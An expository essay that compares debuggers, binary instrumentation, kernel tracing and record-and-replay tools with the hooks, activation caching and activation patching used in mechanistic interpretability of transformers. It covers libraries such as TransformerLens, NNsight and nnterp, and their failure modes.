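# Debuggers, dynamic instrumentation and hooks as precedents for activation caching and patching

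## Program state, activations and the comparison between them

A debugger lets a programmer stop a running program, read the values it holds, change some of them and then resume the program. Programmers use debuggers to find faults in their own code, and binary analysts use them to work out what a compiled program does without its source code. Dynamic binary instrumentation has similar uses. A tool inserts analysis code into a compiled program while the program runs, and the inserted code records what happens.

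Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs, using methods broadly similar to those of debugging and dynamic instrumentation. They attach hooks, which are functions that run at a chosen point in the network's computation and can read or replace the values there. In activation caching, they save those values for later study. In activation patching, they copy values from one run into another and measure how the output changes. The comparison depends on treating a network's intermediate values as the counterpart of a running program's state.

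### Compiled programs

Programmers write most software as source code, in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a sequence of encoded instructions for a processor. Each instruction performs a simple operation, such as copying a value from memory into a register (one of a small number of fast storage slots inside the processor), adding two registers, writing a register back to memory, or jumping to a different instruction if some condition holds. The statement y = x + 5 becomes roughly three instructions, which load the value at one memory address, add 5, and store the result at another address. The binary usually does not contain the names x and y.

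A program's state at a given moment is the contents of its registers and memory, including the call stack. The call stack has one frame for each function still in progress. A frame typically holds the function's local variables and the address where execution resumes after the function returns, so reading the frames in order shows an analyst which chain of calls led to the current point.

In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda records an example from Itay Yona, a specialist in software reverse engineering, of how analysts use breakpoints and the call stack. An analyst wants to find the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, which the program opens by calling a function named MessageBoxA. The analyst sets a breakpoint, which stops execution, on every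 call to that function, enters a wrong number and sees which breakpoint triggers. The call stack then lists the functions that led to that call. Program files can run to hundreds of megabytes, but the analyst has had to read almost none of this one. Nanda had thought that reverse engineers aim to recover the whole source code, and was surprised to hear that they rarely do.

### Static and dynamic analysis

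The Photoshop search is a form of dynamic analysis, which runs a program and observes its execution. Static analysis examines the code without running it. In *Static and dynamic analysis*, Michael Ernst (2003) described what each can and cannot do.

A static analysis reasons about every way a program could behave. Because there may be infinitely many possible runs, it tracks a simplified model of the program's state, so its conclusions hold for every input but are weak. For example, it may establish only that a function returns a non-negative number when the function in fact returns the absolute value of its argument. A dynamic analysis needs no simplification because it works with the values that actually occurred. It can check whether two pointers (variables that hold memory addresses) refer to the same location with one comparison at run time, while even static methods that require a lot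 of computation can fail to give a precise enough answer.

Findings from dynamic analysis may not generalise. If the inputs are untypical, a finding describes the test suite rather than the program, and the analyst often has no easy way to tell which. Ernst nevertheless regarded static and dynamic analysis as more alike than their reputations suggest. Purify and LCLint, two tools for finding memory misuse, apply almost the same rules. Purify adds instructions to the executable that keep a two-bit status for each byte, marking it as unallocated, uninitialised or initialised. These instructions check the status at every access. LCLint tracks the same conditions through the source code without running the program.

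Nanda applies the distinction to networks, describing the study of weights as static analysis and the study of the model on various inputs as dynamic analysis. Caching and patching are dynamic, so Ernst's warning applies to them. A researcher who patches activations on two hundred prompts of one pattern has exact measurements for those two hundred runs, but needs separate evidence that other prompts would give similar results.

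### A transformer's forward pass

Most current language models are transformers. A forward pass is one computation of the network's output from an input. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is enough to show the steps of a forward pass on the prompt "The capital of France is".

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, here one for each of the five words (it splits rarer words into several tokens). For each token, the network looks up a learned vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. These five sums are the starting values of the residual stream, which holds one vector for each token position. Every layer adds its output to these vectors.

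GPT-2 small has twelve layers, and each layer has two parts. The first consists of twelve attention heads, which move information between positions. At every position *i* a head computes three shorter vectors: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. It compares the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

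weight(*i*, *j*) = softmax over *j* ≤ *i* of (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*)

output(*i*) = Σⱼ weight(*i*, *j*) *v*ⱼ

where *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. If a head at the position of "is" gives most of its weight to "France", it copies something about France to the place from which the model will predict the next word. A last matrix then converts the head's output back to 768 numbers.

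The second part of the layer, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and reduces the result to 768 again. The 3,072 units in the middle are the layer's neurons. Both parts add to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so that, apart from a rescaling step before each part, one layer computes

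*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*), then *x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′).

After the twelfth layer, the network rescales the vector at the last position again and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix. The product is a score, called a logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. A model that has learned the relevant fact gives "Paris" a high logit.

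Every intermediate number in this process is an activation. For this one prompt, the residual stream alone has 5 × 13 × 768 = 49,920 activations, counting its values at the start and after each layer. The roughly 124 million parameters, which are the numbers in the matrices and lookup tables, stay the same from one prompt to the next.

### Olah's table of correspondences

In June 2022 the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set programs and networks side by side:

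| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A virtual machine is a program that executes other programs, as the Python interpreter does. The transformer architecture can be seen as an unusual virtual machine, and training as the process that produces the binary it runs. A "feature direction" is a direction in activation space that represents a meaningful property of the input.

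Olah calls the essay a "very informal" discussion of the intuitions behind his own work, although he also thinks the analogy is "quite a deep" one. He reports no experiment to support it. He uses it to take questions that seem obscure for networks and ask them about software, where people know the answers. One such question is how anybody could understand a function when the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Reverse engineers face the same problem and avoid it by reading the code, a finite description that covers every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but an operating system's binary is also very large, and analysts often manage to understand such programs eventually. Olah's argument gives a reason to think that understanding networks is possible, and he infers from it that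 the task should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large program.

Most of the essay concerns the last row. A computer's memory is one long array of bytes, and an analyst must decide which bytes belong together as a variable before asking what the variable means. This is easier because processors operate on whole bytes, so most bytes represent a single thing. Olah suggests that the nonlinear function in an MLP has a similar effect because it acts on each neuron separately, which often pushes features to line up with single neurons. Many neurons do not fit this pattern, and finding a network's variables remains hard. In their conversation, Yona and Nanda identified a large difference between programs and networks on this point. A program usually represents its inputs in standard formats that an analyst already knows, whereas much of the work of analyzing a network is finding the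 representations.

The table has no row for the jump instruction or the call stack, and a standard transformer has little that corresponds to either. It applies the same layers in the same order to every prompt, so a layer, a component and a token position are enough to specify a place in the computation. Mixture-of-experts models are a partial exception because they send each token through a few of many alternative MLPs.

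### Two levels of observation

If the architecture is a virtual machine, ordinary software has to implement it, and that software has its own program state. An observer can therefore watch either the machine or the program that runs on it.

Programmers met this situation long ago with interpreted languages. The standard Python interpreter is a compiled C program, so a programmer who attaches GDB, a widely used debugger, to a running Python script sees C functions. In one listing in Python's guide to debugging its interpreter with GDB, looking up a single name in a dictionary occupies nine frames of the call stack. An extension to GDB recovers the Python level. It finds the C frames that are running the interpreter's main loop, follows a pointer from each to the interpreter's record of a Python function, and prints that function's name, current line and variables. For a sudoku game in the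 guide, a stack at least 41 frames deep in C corresponds to eight entries at the Python level, four of which the extension can read. Data also differs between the levels. The interpreter stores the script's integer 42 as a structure with a type, a size, a reference count and a field that contains 42. Which view a programmer wants depends on whether the fault is in the script or in the interpreter.

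A language model adds more software between the observer and the computation. Python code calls a library such as PyTorch, which launches kernels (functions that run on a graphics processor, or GPU, in thousands of parallel threads). With its Python extension, GDB can show that the process is executing the code for, say, the seventh layer. But the activations are in the GPU's memory, and the debugger on the host shows little more than a reference to them. It also cannot step into the arithmetic. Huang and Wu (2025) explain in *Neutrino* that the host operating system treats a GPU kernel as one indivisible operation, and that the usual Linux debugging and tracing facilities cannot look inside it.

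*NVBit* (2019), a research prototype from NVIDIA, brought dynamic binary instrumentation to the company's GPUs. When the GPU loads a function for the first time, a tool built on NVBit can insert calls to its own code before or after any machine instruction, without needing the program's source. The inserted code can inspect all the state that the instruction set exposes, and it can alter registers. NVIDIA lists counting instructions and tracing memory references as typical uses. The method is slow because each call must save the program's state and restore it afterwards.

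Huang and Wu's Neutrino instead writes tracing probes, instrumentation points that a user can switch on to record an event, into the kernel's assembly code. Light probes that count operations or measure how long blocks of threads run slow a kernel by about 4 per cent on average, while one that logs every memory access makes it about seven times slower. Huang and Wu used Neutrino to profile whole forward passes of Llama 3 models. In a simpler case, they examined the PyTorch command that fills a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with zeros. Assigning 32,768 small blocks of threads to the hardware took about a fifth of the time, and a replacement kernel cut the total from 34.5 to 24.6 microseconds.

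*Xtrace* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces FlashAttention-3, a heavily optimised attention kernel. Two existing tools, including Neutrino, had inflated the share of time that the threads computing attention spent in the softmax, to 72 to 78 per cent. These tools insert tracing probes before compilation, which prevents the compiler from overlapping some of the steps. Across three kernels, their instrumented binaries kept at worst 8 to 48 per cent of the original instructions. Xtrace splices its probes into the finished binary, keeps 94 to 98 per cent of the original instructions and adds at most 2.8 per cent to the running time. Its traces helped a coding agent reach the same attention speed in 3.9 times fewer iterations. *Warpline* (2026) also inserts tracing probes into compiled kernels to help agents optimise them.

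These facts describe how well the machine runs, and nearly all of them would hold for an untrained network. A matrix multiplication carries out the same loads, multiplications and additions whatever numbers the matrices contain. Replacing GPT-2's trained parameters with random ones makes its output nonsense but hardly changes its kernels, memory addresses or timings. Such facts about a Python interpreter reveal more about the script it is running, because the interpreter follows different paths through its C code for different scripts.

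The activations pass through registers that NVBit and Neutrino can read, but the values come labelled by thread and instruction. A researcher would have to reconstruct how the kernel divides its arrays among threads to learn that a certain number belongs to the residual stream at "is" after the sixth layer. Huang and Wu acknowledge that assembly code alone lacks even the shapes of the tensors, the arrays of numbers on which the network operates, and they added a link to PyTorch to recover the shapes.

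A hook on a tensor directly receives what that reconstruction would produce. A hook on the output of the sixth layer receives five vectors of 768 numbers, one vector for each word of the prompt about France. The Python extension for GDB can also show variable names, because the interpreter keeps them, so it can print "n = 5" next to the function that is using n. GPT-2 has no record of a name for any of the 768 numbers, or of whether a single number is the right unit to name.

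## How breakpoints and hooks intercept execution

Debuggers and hooks both run an observer's code at a chosen point in another computation. PyTorch checks for hooks every time it runs a layer, but a processor running a binary makes no such check, so a debugger has to alter the program or use special hardware to gain control.

### Software breakpoints

On x86 processors, a debugger usually sets a breakpoint by overwriting one byte of the program. The debugger is a separate process, and on Linux it uses ptrace, a system call that lets one process control another and read or write its registers and memory.

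The tutorial *How debuggers work* (2011) demonstrates the procedure by stopping a small program after it prints "Hello," and before it prints "world!". The first instruction after "Hello," is at address 0x8048096 and consists of the bytes BA 07 00 00 00, which put the number 7 into a register. The debugger reads the start of this instruction through ptrace and keeps a copy. It then replaces BA with CC, the code for the int 3 instruction, and lets the program run.

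The program prints "Hello," and reaches CC, a trap instruction that makes the processor suspend the program, save its state and jump to a routine the operating system has set up. The operating system stops the process and notifies the debugger. The programmer can then inspect or change the program's state.

The processor has already executed the trap, so its instruction pointer (the register that holds the address of the next instruction) contains 0x8048097, one byte too far. Before resuming, the debugger writes BA back and subtracts one from the pointer. The program then executes the original instruction and prints "world!".

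This removes the breakpoint. To keep it, the debugger makes the processor execute only the restored instruction (single-stepping), then writes CC again before letting the program continue. In the tutorial's other example, a loop calls the same function four times, and the program stops at the breakpoint each time.

Most trap instructions of this kind take two bytes, but int 3 has a special one-byte encoding. The shortest x86 instructions are also one byte long, so a two-byte trap in place of one of them would overwrite the start of the next instruction. If the program then jumped directly to that instruction, the processor would read the trap's second byte as the start of an instruction.

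### Watchpoints

A breakpoint requires a location in the code, but programmers often know only that a variable has the wrong value, not which instruction put it there. In that case they can use a watchpoint, which stops the program when it accesses a chosen piece of memory. According to Sourceware's *Watchpoints*, a guide to the internals of GDB, 32-bit x86 processors have four debug registers for this, each covering at most 4 bytes. GDB can combine them to cover 16 bytes. Hardware breakpoints use the same four registers, which leaves fewer for watchpoints.

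If hardware watchpoints cannot cover the data, GDB single-steps through the program and tests the value after every instruction. *Setting watchpoints*, a page from an old GNU manual for GDB, describes this as hundreds of times slower than normal execution, whereas hardware watchpoints do not slow the program down.

A residual stream vector in GPT-2 small contains 768 numbers of 32 bits each, and the four debug registers would cover only 4 of them. But interpretability researchers have little need for watchpoints, because the order of computation in a transformer is fixed. The residual stream after the sixth layer is the sum of its starting value and the outputs of six attention blocks and six MLPs, so an unexpected value there must come from those terms.

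### Finding a place to stop

In a large program, choosing where to put the breakpoint can be most of the work. Yona avoids this work when searching for Photoshop's serial-number check by starting from MessageBoxA, the Windows function that displays the pop-up. A program that calls MessageBoxA has to identify it to Windows, typically in an "import table" inside the binary, so that Windows can connect the call to the right code. The analyst therefore knows the function's name and documented purpose, and knows that the program has to call it to show the pop-up.

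Analysts can also use landmarks that have no names. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona gives the example of floating-point multiplication, which is rare in most code but common in image decompression. If a block of code contains many of these multiplications, and the code that handles input images calls it, it is very likely a decompressor. The call alone would be only weak evidence. Yona's hardest case is a binary from an unfamiliar router, where the analyst may not recognise even the processor or the operating system. The analyst then has to start from things that nearly all software does, such as looping and moving data in memory.

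The only points in a transformer that are reliably recognizable are the input tokens and the output logits. The modules in between have names, but a name like "layer 6, MLP" describes a location, not a purpose. A researcher can place a hook almost anywhere within seconds, but usually has no equivalent of MessageBoxA to suggest where to begin. Activation patching is largely a way to find out where to look.

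### Trampolines and library interposition

Each time a program reaches a breakpoint, the operating system must stop it, switch to the debugger and later switch back. A person at a keyboard will not notice the delay, but it adds up when the breakpoint is in a function that the program calls millions of times. *Detours* (Hunt and Brubacher, 1999) describes a faster method that runs the observer's code inside the program.

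Detours is a Microsoft Research library for intercepting functions in Windows programs. It overwrites the start of a target function with a five-byte jump to a "detour" function that the user has written. Before doing this, it copies whole instructions totaling at least five bytes from the start of the target into a separate piece of code called a trampoline, which ends with a jump to the rest of the target.

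When the program calls the target, the detour function runs first and receives the arguments. It can call the trampoline, which executes the copied instructions and then the rest of the original function, and it can inspect or change the result before returning it. It can also skip the original function. Hunt and Brubacher knew of no earlier package that kept the original available in this way. Previous systems ran the inserted code and then continued with the target. Detours cannot intercept a function shorter than five bytes, and the programmer must ensure that no other thread is running while the library rewrites the code.

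Hunt and Brubacher timed several methods on a 200 MHz Pentium Pro:

| Method | Empty function | CoCreateInstance |
|---|---|---|
| Direct call | 0.113 µs | 14.836 µs |
| Detour | 0.145 µs | 15.194 µs |
| Breakpoint | 229.564 µs | 265.851 µs |

In 1999, a detour made CoCreateInstance, a Windows function that does a realistic amount of work, 2.4 per cent slower, while a breakpoint made it about 18 times slower. Computers are much faster now, but a jump within one program still takes far less time than stopping it and switching to another.

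Library interposition changes how the operating system connects a program to its libraries, without changing the program's instructions. When a Linux program starts, the loader matches each function name the program needs with the first library that provides it. Conrod's *Tutorial* explains that a user can list a library of wrapper functions in a setting called LD_PRELOAD, which makes the loader read that library before any other. If the library contains its own version of malloc, the standard function for allocating memory, the program's calls to malloc go to that version.

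The Linux tool ltrace prints the library calls that a program makes, using breakpoints to detect them. A call from a program to a shared library passes through a procedure linkage table, which has an entry for each function. Red Hat's *ltrace for RHEL 6 and 7* (2014) explains that ltrace sets a breakpoint on every entry and uses the entry to identify which function the program called.

To print the arguments correctly, ltrace also needs a description of their types. If it finds none, it defaults to four integers, so it can print a meaningless value even when it has intercepted the call correctly. In Red Hat's trace of the echo command, for example, it shows a call to \_\_cxa\_atexit with 0x736c6974756572 as the fourth argument, although the function takes only three. Read as text, the number spells "reutils", presumably left over from the word "coreutils", which the program had used just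 before.

### Forward hooks

PyTorch represents a network as a tree of modules. In GPT-2, each layer is a module that contains smaller modules for attention and the MLP. When a program calls a module, PyTorch's own code runs first and then calls the module's "forward" function, which does the arithmetic. PyTorch looks for hooks immediately before and after this step. In simplified form, a hook that reads a layer's output and one that replaces it look like this:

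```
saved = {}

def read(module, inputs, output):
    saved["layer 6"] = copy(output)

def replace(module, inputs, output):
    return new_output

handle = layer_6.register_forward_hook(read)
model(prompt)
handle.remove()
```

The registration line adds the function "read" to a list attached to the sixth layer. During the forward pass, PyTorch computes the layer's output and then calls every function on the list with the module, its inputs and its output. Since "read" returns nothing, the original output continues to the seventh layer. If the researcher registers "replace" instead, PyTorch passes on the output that "replace" returns, and all later layers compute from it. The last line removes the hook from the list.

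PyTorch also offers a pre-hook, which runs before the module and can change its inputs. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give an example in *NNsight and NDIF*, using Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". They attach a pre-hook to the last matrix in one of the model's MLPs, whose inputs are the activations of the layer's neurons. The hook sets three of these activations to 10 at the last token position. This inverts the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie".

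A forward hook is more like a detour than a breakpoint. It runs in the same process as the code it intercepts, and the computation continues without waiting for a person. But unlike a detour, it cannot skip the original function, because it runs after the layer has computed its output, even when it replaces that output.

### Interpretability libraries

Researchers can write every hook by hand, but this is laborious when an experiment covers hundreds of places in several models. Libraries that help with this differ in whether they run the original model code and in how researchers specify a change.

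TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, contains its own implementations of common transformers. These include named hook points, small modules that return their input unchanged and exist only so that researchers can attach hooks to them. Values that a standard implementation computes in the middle of a module, such as attention weights, can therefore have their own hook points, with the same names in every supported model. But somebody has to write a new implementation for each architecture. Johnson (2024) pointed out in *Penzai + Treescope* that TransformerLens also lacked efficient text generation and could not spread a model over several devices.

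NNsight works with the original model code. The researcher writes what looks like ordinary PyTorch inside a marked block. NNsight records these operations as an "intervention graph", joins it to the model's own computation graph, and runs the two together when the block ends. Links called getters take values out of the model, and links called setters put values back in. The combined graph cannot contain a loop, so a researcher can use an activation from layer 3 to change layer 8, but not the reverse, in the same forward pass.

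A programmer at a breakpoint can look at a value and then decide what to do, but an NNsight user has to write the whole intervention in advance and receives only the values marked for saving. Writing it in advance lets the user send the experiment to another computer. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues built NDIF, a service that keeps large models in memory and runs experiments from many researchers on the same copy.

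Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues were responding to a gap between the models researchers studied and the best ones available. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Much better open models existed by then. They suggest this is partly because large models are difficult to run, although a survey of which models researchers used cannot establish why they chose them.

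Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) introduced *pyvene*, a library that lets researchers describe an intervention in a configuration listing the layer, the component and the kind of change. Because this description is data, not code, researchers can save it and publish it with the model. The library uses hooks to read and set the activations.

pyvene also handles modules that run more than once. A recurrent network applies the same module at every step of its input, so an ordinary hook intended for the sixth step runs at all the others too, much as the breakpoint in the loop stopped the program four times. pyvene keeps track of the step for each hook and acts only at the chosen one. Transformers raise a similar problem when they generate text, because the model runs every layer again for each new token. A pyvene user can choose at which of these steps to intervene. Wu and colleagues acknowledge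 that supporting complicated interventions makes the library less efficient.

Johnson's Penzai replaces hooks with direct edits to the model's structure. It represents a model as a data structure with a visible part for each operation, including the softmax inside attention. A researcher selects parts by type or position, replaces them or inserts new ones, and gets an edited copy of the model. This is closer to editing a program's source code than to intercepting a binary. It makes larger changes easier than hooks do, such as replacing an MLP with a linear approximation. The model must first be in Penzai's format, and Johnson supplies versions of Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Pythia.

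Dumas (2025) built *nnterp* to combine the consistent names of TransformerLens with the original model code that NNsight runs. Model developers name their modules differently. For example, the list of layers is transformer.h in GPT-2 and model.layers in Llama. nnterp gives modules common names across more than 50 model variants, so the same experiment can run on each without changes.

Several tools for studying neural networks have "debugger" in their names, including TensorFlow Debugger (2016), LM-Debugger (2022) and OpenAI's Transformer Debugger (2024). Anthropic's Garcon (2021), which gave researchers access to the inside of large models, does not. The names show that developers recognised a resemblance, but they are poor evidence that anyone adapted the mechanisms of GDB or Detours. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues document different sources for NNsight. They take its definition of a computation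 graph from Theano, an early deep learning framework, and its method of deferring execution from the way such frameworks prepare to calculate gradients.

### Where hooks fail

A forgotten hook can go unnoticed because, unlike a breakpoint, it doesn't stop the program. If a researcher runs the "truth" example and omits the line that removes the hook, the three neurons stay at 10 for every later prompt in that session, and the outputs may look normal. Johnson lists having to keep track of active hooks as a drawback of TransformerLens. NNsight and Penzai make this mistake less likely, NNsight by tying each intervention to one block of code and Penzai by leaving the original model unchanged.

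Hooks also depend on the form in which a module returns its output. In 2025, version 4.54 of Hugging Face's transformers library, which supplies the standard code for many open models, changed the layers of Llama and Qwen. They had returned a tuple (a short list of items) with the activations first, but now returned the activations directly. Code that still took the first item would get the activations for the first prompt in a batch. As with ltrace's imaginary fourth argument, the interception worked but its result was misinterpreted. PyTorch accepts the request as valid, so the code may not raise an error, and Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

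nnterp runs several tests when it loads a model. It checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one and that interventions affect the output. These tests detected the Hugging Face change on the day it appeared. Dumas presents them as sanity checks, however, and warns that subtler errors could pass.

Other failures occur because the hook can't access the value. An ordinary hook can access only a module's inputs and outputs, but attention weights are created and discarded inside the module. NNsight has added a way to reach variables within a module's forward function, and nnterp uses it to read and change attention weights. This depends on the details of the code, so access can break if a new Hugging Face release renames the variable. Dumas lists four model classes for which support was still unfinished.

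A hook may have no variable to read when a model uses an optimised attention kernel such as FlashAttention. A straightforward implementation stores the full table of attention weights in GPU memory, then multiplies it by the values. FlashAttention processes the keys and values in blocks and keeps running totals, so the full table never exists in memory. Neural network compilers cause the same problem when they fuse several operations into one kernel and leave the intermediate results in registers.

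Ordinary compilers cause this problem too. An optimising compiler may remove a variable, or keep it in a register for only a few instructions, and GDB then prints "optimized out" instead of its value. The compiler may also copy a short function into the code that calls it, which leaves no call to intercept. Binghamton University warns in its guide to ltrace that such optimisations reduce what the tool can show.

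Programmers usually solve this by recompiling the program with fewer optimisations. Similarly, nnterp users who want attention weights have to switch to a slower "eager" implementation, which computes them as a separate tensor. The researcher then observes a different program from the one that would normally run. The mathematics is the same, but adding numbers in a different order changes the rounding.

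Reimplementing a model carries the same risk, and Dumas cites numerical mismatch with the original model as a disadvantage of TransformerLens. Some differences are deliberate: by default, the library's original model class adjusts the weights as it loads them, for example so that each component's contribution to the residual stream has a mean of zero. For GPT-2, this changes the activations but leaves the output probabilities the same apart from rounding. A researcher who compares only the outputs of the two versions would miss the change and could be misled by copying an activation from one version into the other.

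## How tracing, replay and caching record a run

A breakpoint or hook gives an observer access to one moment of a computation. To study a whole run, the observer has to save some of its values, and programs produce values much faster than disks can store them. A processor core that executes three billion instructions a second, each writing one 8-byte register, generates 24 GB of values every second. Programmers therefore record selected events, or log a program's inputs and recompute everything else later. Interpretability researchers can often save the activations themselves, because a forward pass is short and they know in advance how many activations it will produce.

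### Tracing a live system

In *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems*, Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal (2004) describe DTrace, which they built at Sun Microsystems for its Solaris operating system. They intended it for computers already in use, where an engineer cannot restart programs or risk a crash.

DTrace offers tracing probes in ordinary programs and throughout the kernel, the core of the operating system. One component supplies a tracing probe at the entry to and return from nearly every kernel function, so even the smallest systems have around 30,000. While a tracing probe is off, it is only an entry in a list, and the kernel runs its original instructions at full speed. When a user switches it on, DTrace replaces an instruction in the running kernel. The replacement is a jump to a trampoline on Sun's SPARC processors, as in Detours, and a trap on x86 processors, as in a debugger's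 breakpoint.

Some other tracing systems compiled a permanent check into the kernel at each trace point to test whether tracing was on. Each check takes little time, but the combined time limits how many points developers will accept. The Linux Trace Toolkit of the time had only about 45 kinds of event. PyTorch's check for hooks is also permanent, but it takes far less time than the matrix multiplications around it.

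DTrace users write short scripts in a language called D, which resembles C. This one counts how often each Firefox process reads from a file or network connection:

```
syscall::read:entry
/execname == "firefox"/
{
    @calls[pid] = count();
}
```

The first line names a tracing probe. The condition between slashes is a predicate, which DTrace tests each time the probe fires. If the condition holds, DTrace runs the action in braces, which here adds one to the count for that process. DTrace keeps one number per process, however many reads occur.

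Cantrill and colleagues call this aggregation. It works for any summary that DTrace can calculate on parts of the data and then combine, such as a count, a sum or a maximum. Each processor keeps its own partial result, and DTrace merges them at the end. A median does not work because it requires the individual values. Researchers who study neural networks can use the same method to find a layer's mean activation over a billion tokens, with a hook that keeps only a running sum and a count.

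Sometimes a user cannot tell whether an event matters until later. If a system call fails once in a thousand calls, the user needs the events that led up to the failure. DTrace can record events provisionally, then keep them if the call fails and discard them if it succeeds.

DTrace has several protections that PyTorch hooks lack. Its scripts run inside the kernel, where they could easily crash the machine, so DTrace restricts what they can do. It translates them into a small instruction set that allows only forward jumps, so they cannot loop and always finish. If a script divides by zero or tries to read an invalid address, DTrace abandons the action and reports an error. Scripts cannot write to kernel memory or change registers, although users with sufficient privileges can take a few disruptive actions, such as stopping a process. When DTrace runs out of space for new records, it counts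 the ones it drops.

Cantrill and colleagues describe using DTrace on a slow server at Sun with 10 processors and about 170 users. A standard monitoring tool showed an unusual number of cross-calls, in which one processor makes another run a function, but could not show their source. A DTrace script that counted cross-calls by program showed that the X servers, which draw each user's windows, caused nearly all of the cross-calls that came from applications. A second script showed that they did so by releasing memory thousands of times a second. Six X servers did most of this, and their call stacks showed that they were creating and destroying off-screen images.

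The engineers then recorded which program each X server woke after allocating memory. It was usually a stock ticker, which created and destroyed a resource-intensive graphics object every 10 milliseconds. Stopping the six copies of the ticker reduced cross-calls by 64 per cent. The ticker did very little work itself, so engineers using tools that examined one process at a time had no reason to suspect it. They used each script to answer one narrow question and had to run another on the live system to answer the next. With saved activations, a researcher can investigate the next question using the same run.

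On Linux, eBPF is now used for much of what DTrace did on Solaris. A user loads a small program into the kernel and attaches it to a function, a system call or a predefined tracing probe. Before the program can run, a verifier in the kernel checks that it will finish and that it accesses only permitted memory. Early versions banned loops, as DTrace does, but since 2019 the verifier has accepted loops it can prove will end. eBPF programs can keep counts and histograms in shared tables, so they too can summarise events without storing each one.

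### Replaying a program from its inputs

Tracing is less helpful for a fault that appears in one run out of a thousand, because the programmer may not have chosen the right events to record before it happened. Record and replay preserves the whole run. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a tool that began at Mozilla for debugging Firefox on ordinary Linux computers. rr relies on processors being mostly deterministic, which means that the same instructions produce the same results from the same starting state. It logs what enters the program from outside and lets the processor recompute the rest.

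Most of the log is the results of system calls, such as the contents of a file or a message from the network. rr also records when the operating system interrupts the program with a signal, and the results of the few processor instructions that are not deterministic, such as one that reads a clock. If two threads on different cores write to the same memory, the result can depend on which writes first, so rr runs only one thread at a time and logs when it switches between them.

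To repeat a switch or a signal at the same moment in the replayed run, rr identifies the moment by the number of conditional branches completed and the values of the general-purpose registers. It counts branches because that was the one reliable counter O'Callahan and colleagues found in modern Intel processors. Counts of executed instructions on x86 processors are not reliable enough. For example, an instruction that triggers a page fault runs again, and the processor counts it twice. In a few cases two different moments had the same branch count and registers, which caused errors when programmers used rr to step backwards. Adding some data from the call stack solved the problem.

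During replay, rr sets a temporary breakpoint at the next system call. When the program reaches it, rr skips the call and writes the recorded results into registers and memory, so the program does not contact the network or read files again. With a few exceptions, its registers and memory match the original run exactly, and a programmer can examine them with a debugger as often as necessary. To move backwards, rr restores an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the process) and runs forward to the desired point. It can usually create a checkpoint in less than 10 milliseconds.

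O'Callahan and colleagues measured how long five tasks took with rr, relative to running normally:

| Task | Recording | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Copying files | 1.49× | 0.72× |
| Firefox tests | 1.49× | 1.01× |
| Samba network test | 1.57× | 1.23× |
| JavaScript benchmark | 1.79× | 1.56× |
| Building software in parallel | 7.85× | 11.93× |

Replaying the file copy is faster than the original because rr skips most of the system calls' work. The software build is much slower because it normally uses several cores and starts 2,430 processes, most of them short-lived. An early design stopped the program and switched to rr twice for every system call, which made recording the file copy 24.5 times slower than normal. The final version handles common system calls inside the program's process and avoids copying file data where possible.

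rr's logs are often small, but their size depends on the task. The Firefox tests produced 0.79 MB of compressed data per second, while the file copy produced 19 MB per second, plus 586 MB of file data that rr could preserve without physically copying it. O'Callahan and colleagues report that storage has not been a concern for users, but *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes the logs as "quite large" and proposes logging only thread scheduling and the messages between threads.

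Binary analysts have long been able to observe programs almost completely. With rr, an analyst can recover the value of any register or memory location in a recorded process at any point in the run. Earlier products such as VMware Workstation could record and replay an entire virtual machine, including its operating system. An emulator, which imitates a processor in software, can expose every value in the imitated machine. These methods slow the program, complicate the setup, or both, and tools that instrument every instruction are often slower still. The main advantage with neural networks is that similarly complete observation adds little computation or setup, and the recorded values are already divided by layer and token position.

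rr cannot simply record a language model that runs on a GPU. A GPU can write to memory it shares with a program at moments rr cannot log, so rr blocks direct access to it. Researchers who want to repeat a forward pass must instead save the tokens and run the model again.

### The cost of activation caching

Activation caching avoids the second run, and the storage it needs is easy to calculate. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a residual stream of width 4,096, as Llama 3.1 8B does, and the researcher saves one residual stream vector per layer as 16-bit numbers. Each token then takes

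32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 262,144 bytes = 256 KiB.

One million tokens take about 262 GB, and a single prompt of 4,096 tokens takes 1 GiB. Attention weights take much more space. Each head has a weight for every pair of positions, so with 32 heads per layer, the same prompt takes

32 × 32 × 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes = 32 GiB.

Almost half of these weights are zero because a head cannot attend to later positions, so a researcher could leave them out. Doubling the prompt length would still roughly quadruple the storage for attention weights, but only double the storage for the residual stream. In this model, the full attention tables take up more space than the residual stream for any prompt longer than 128 tokens.

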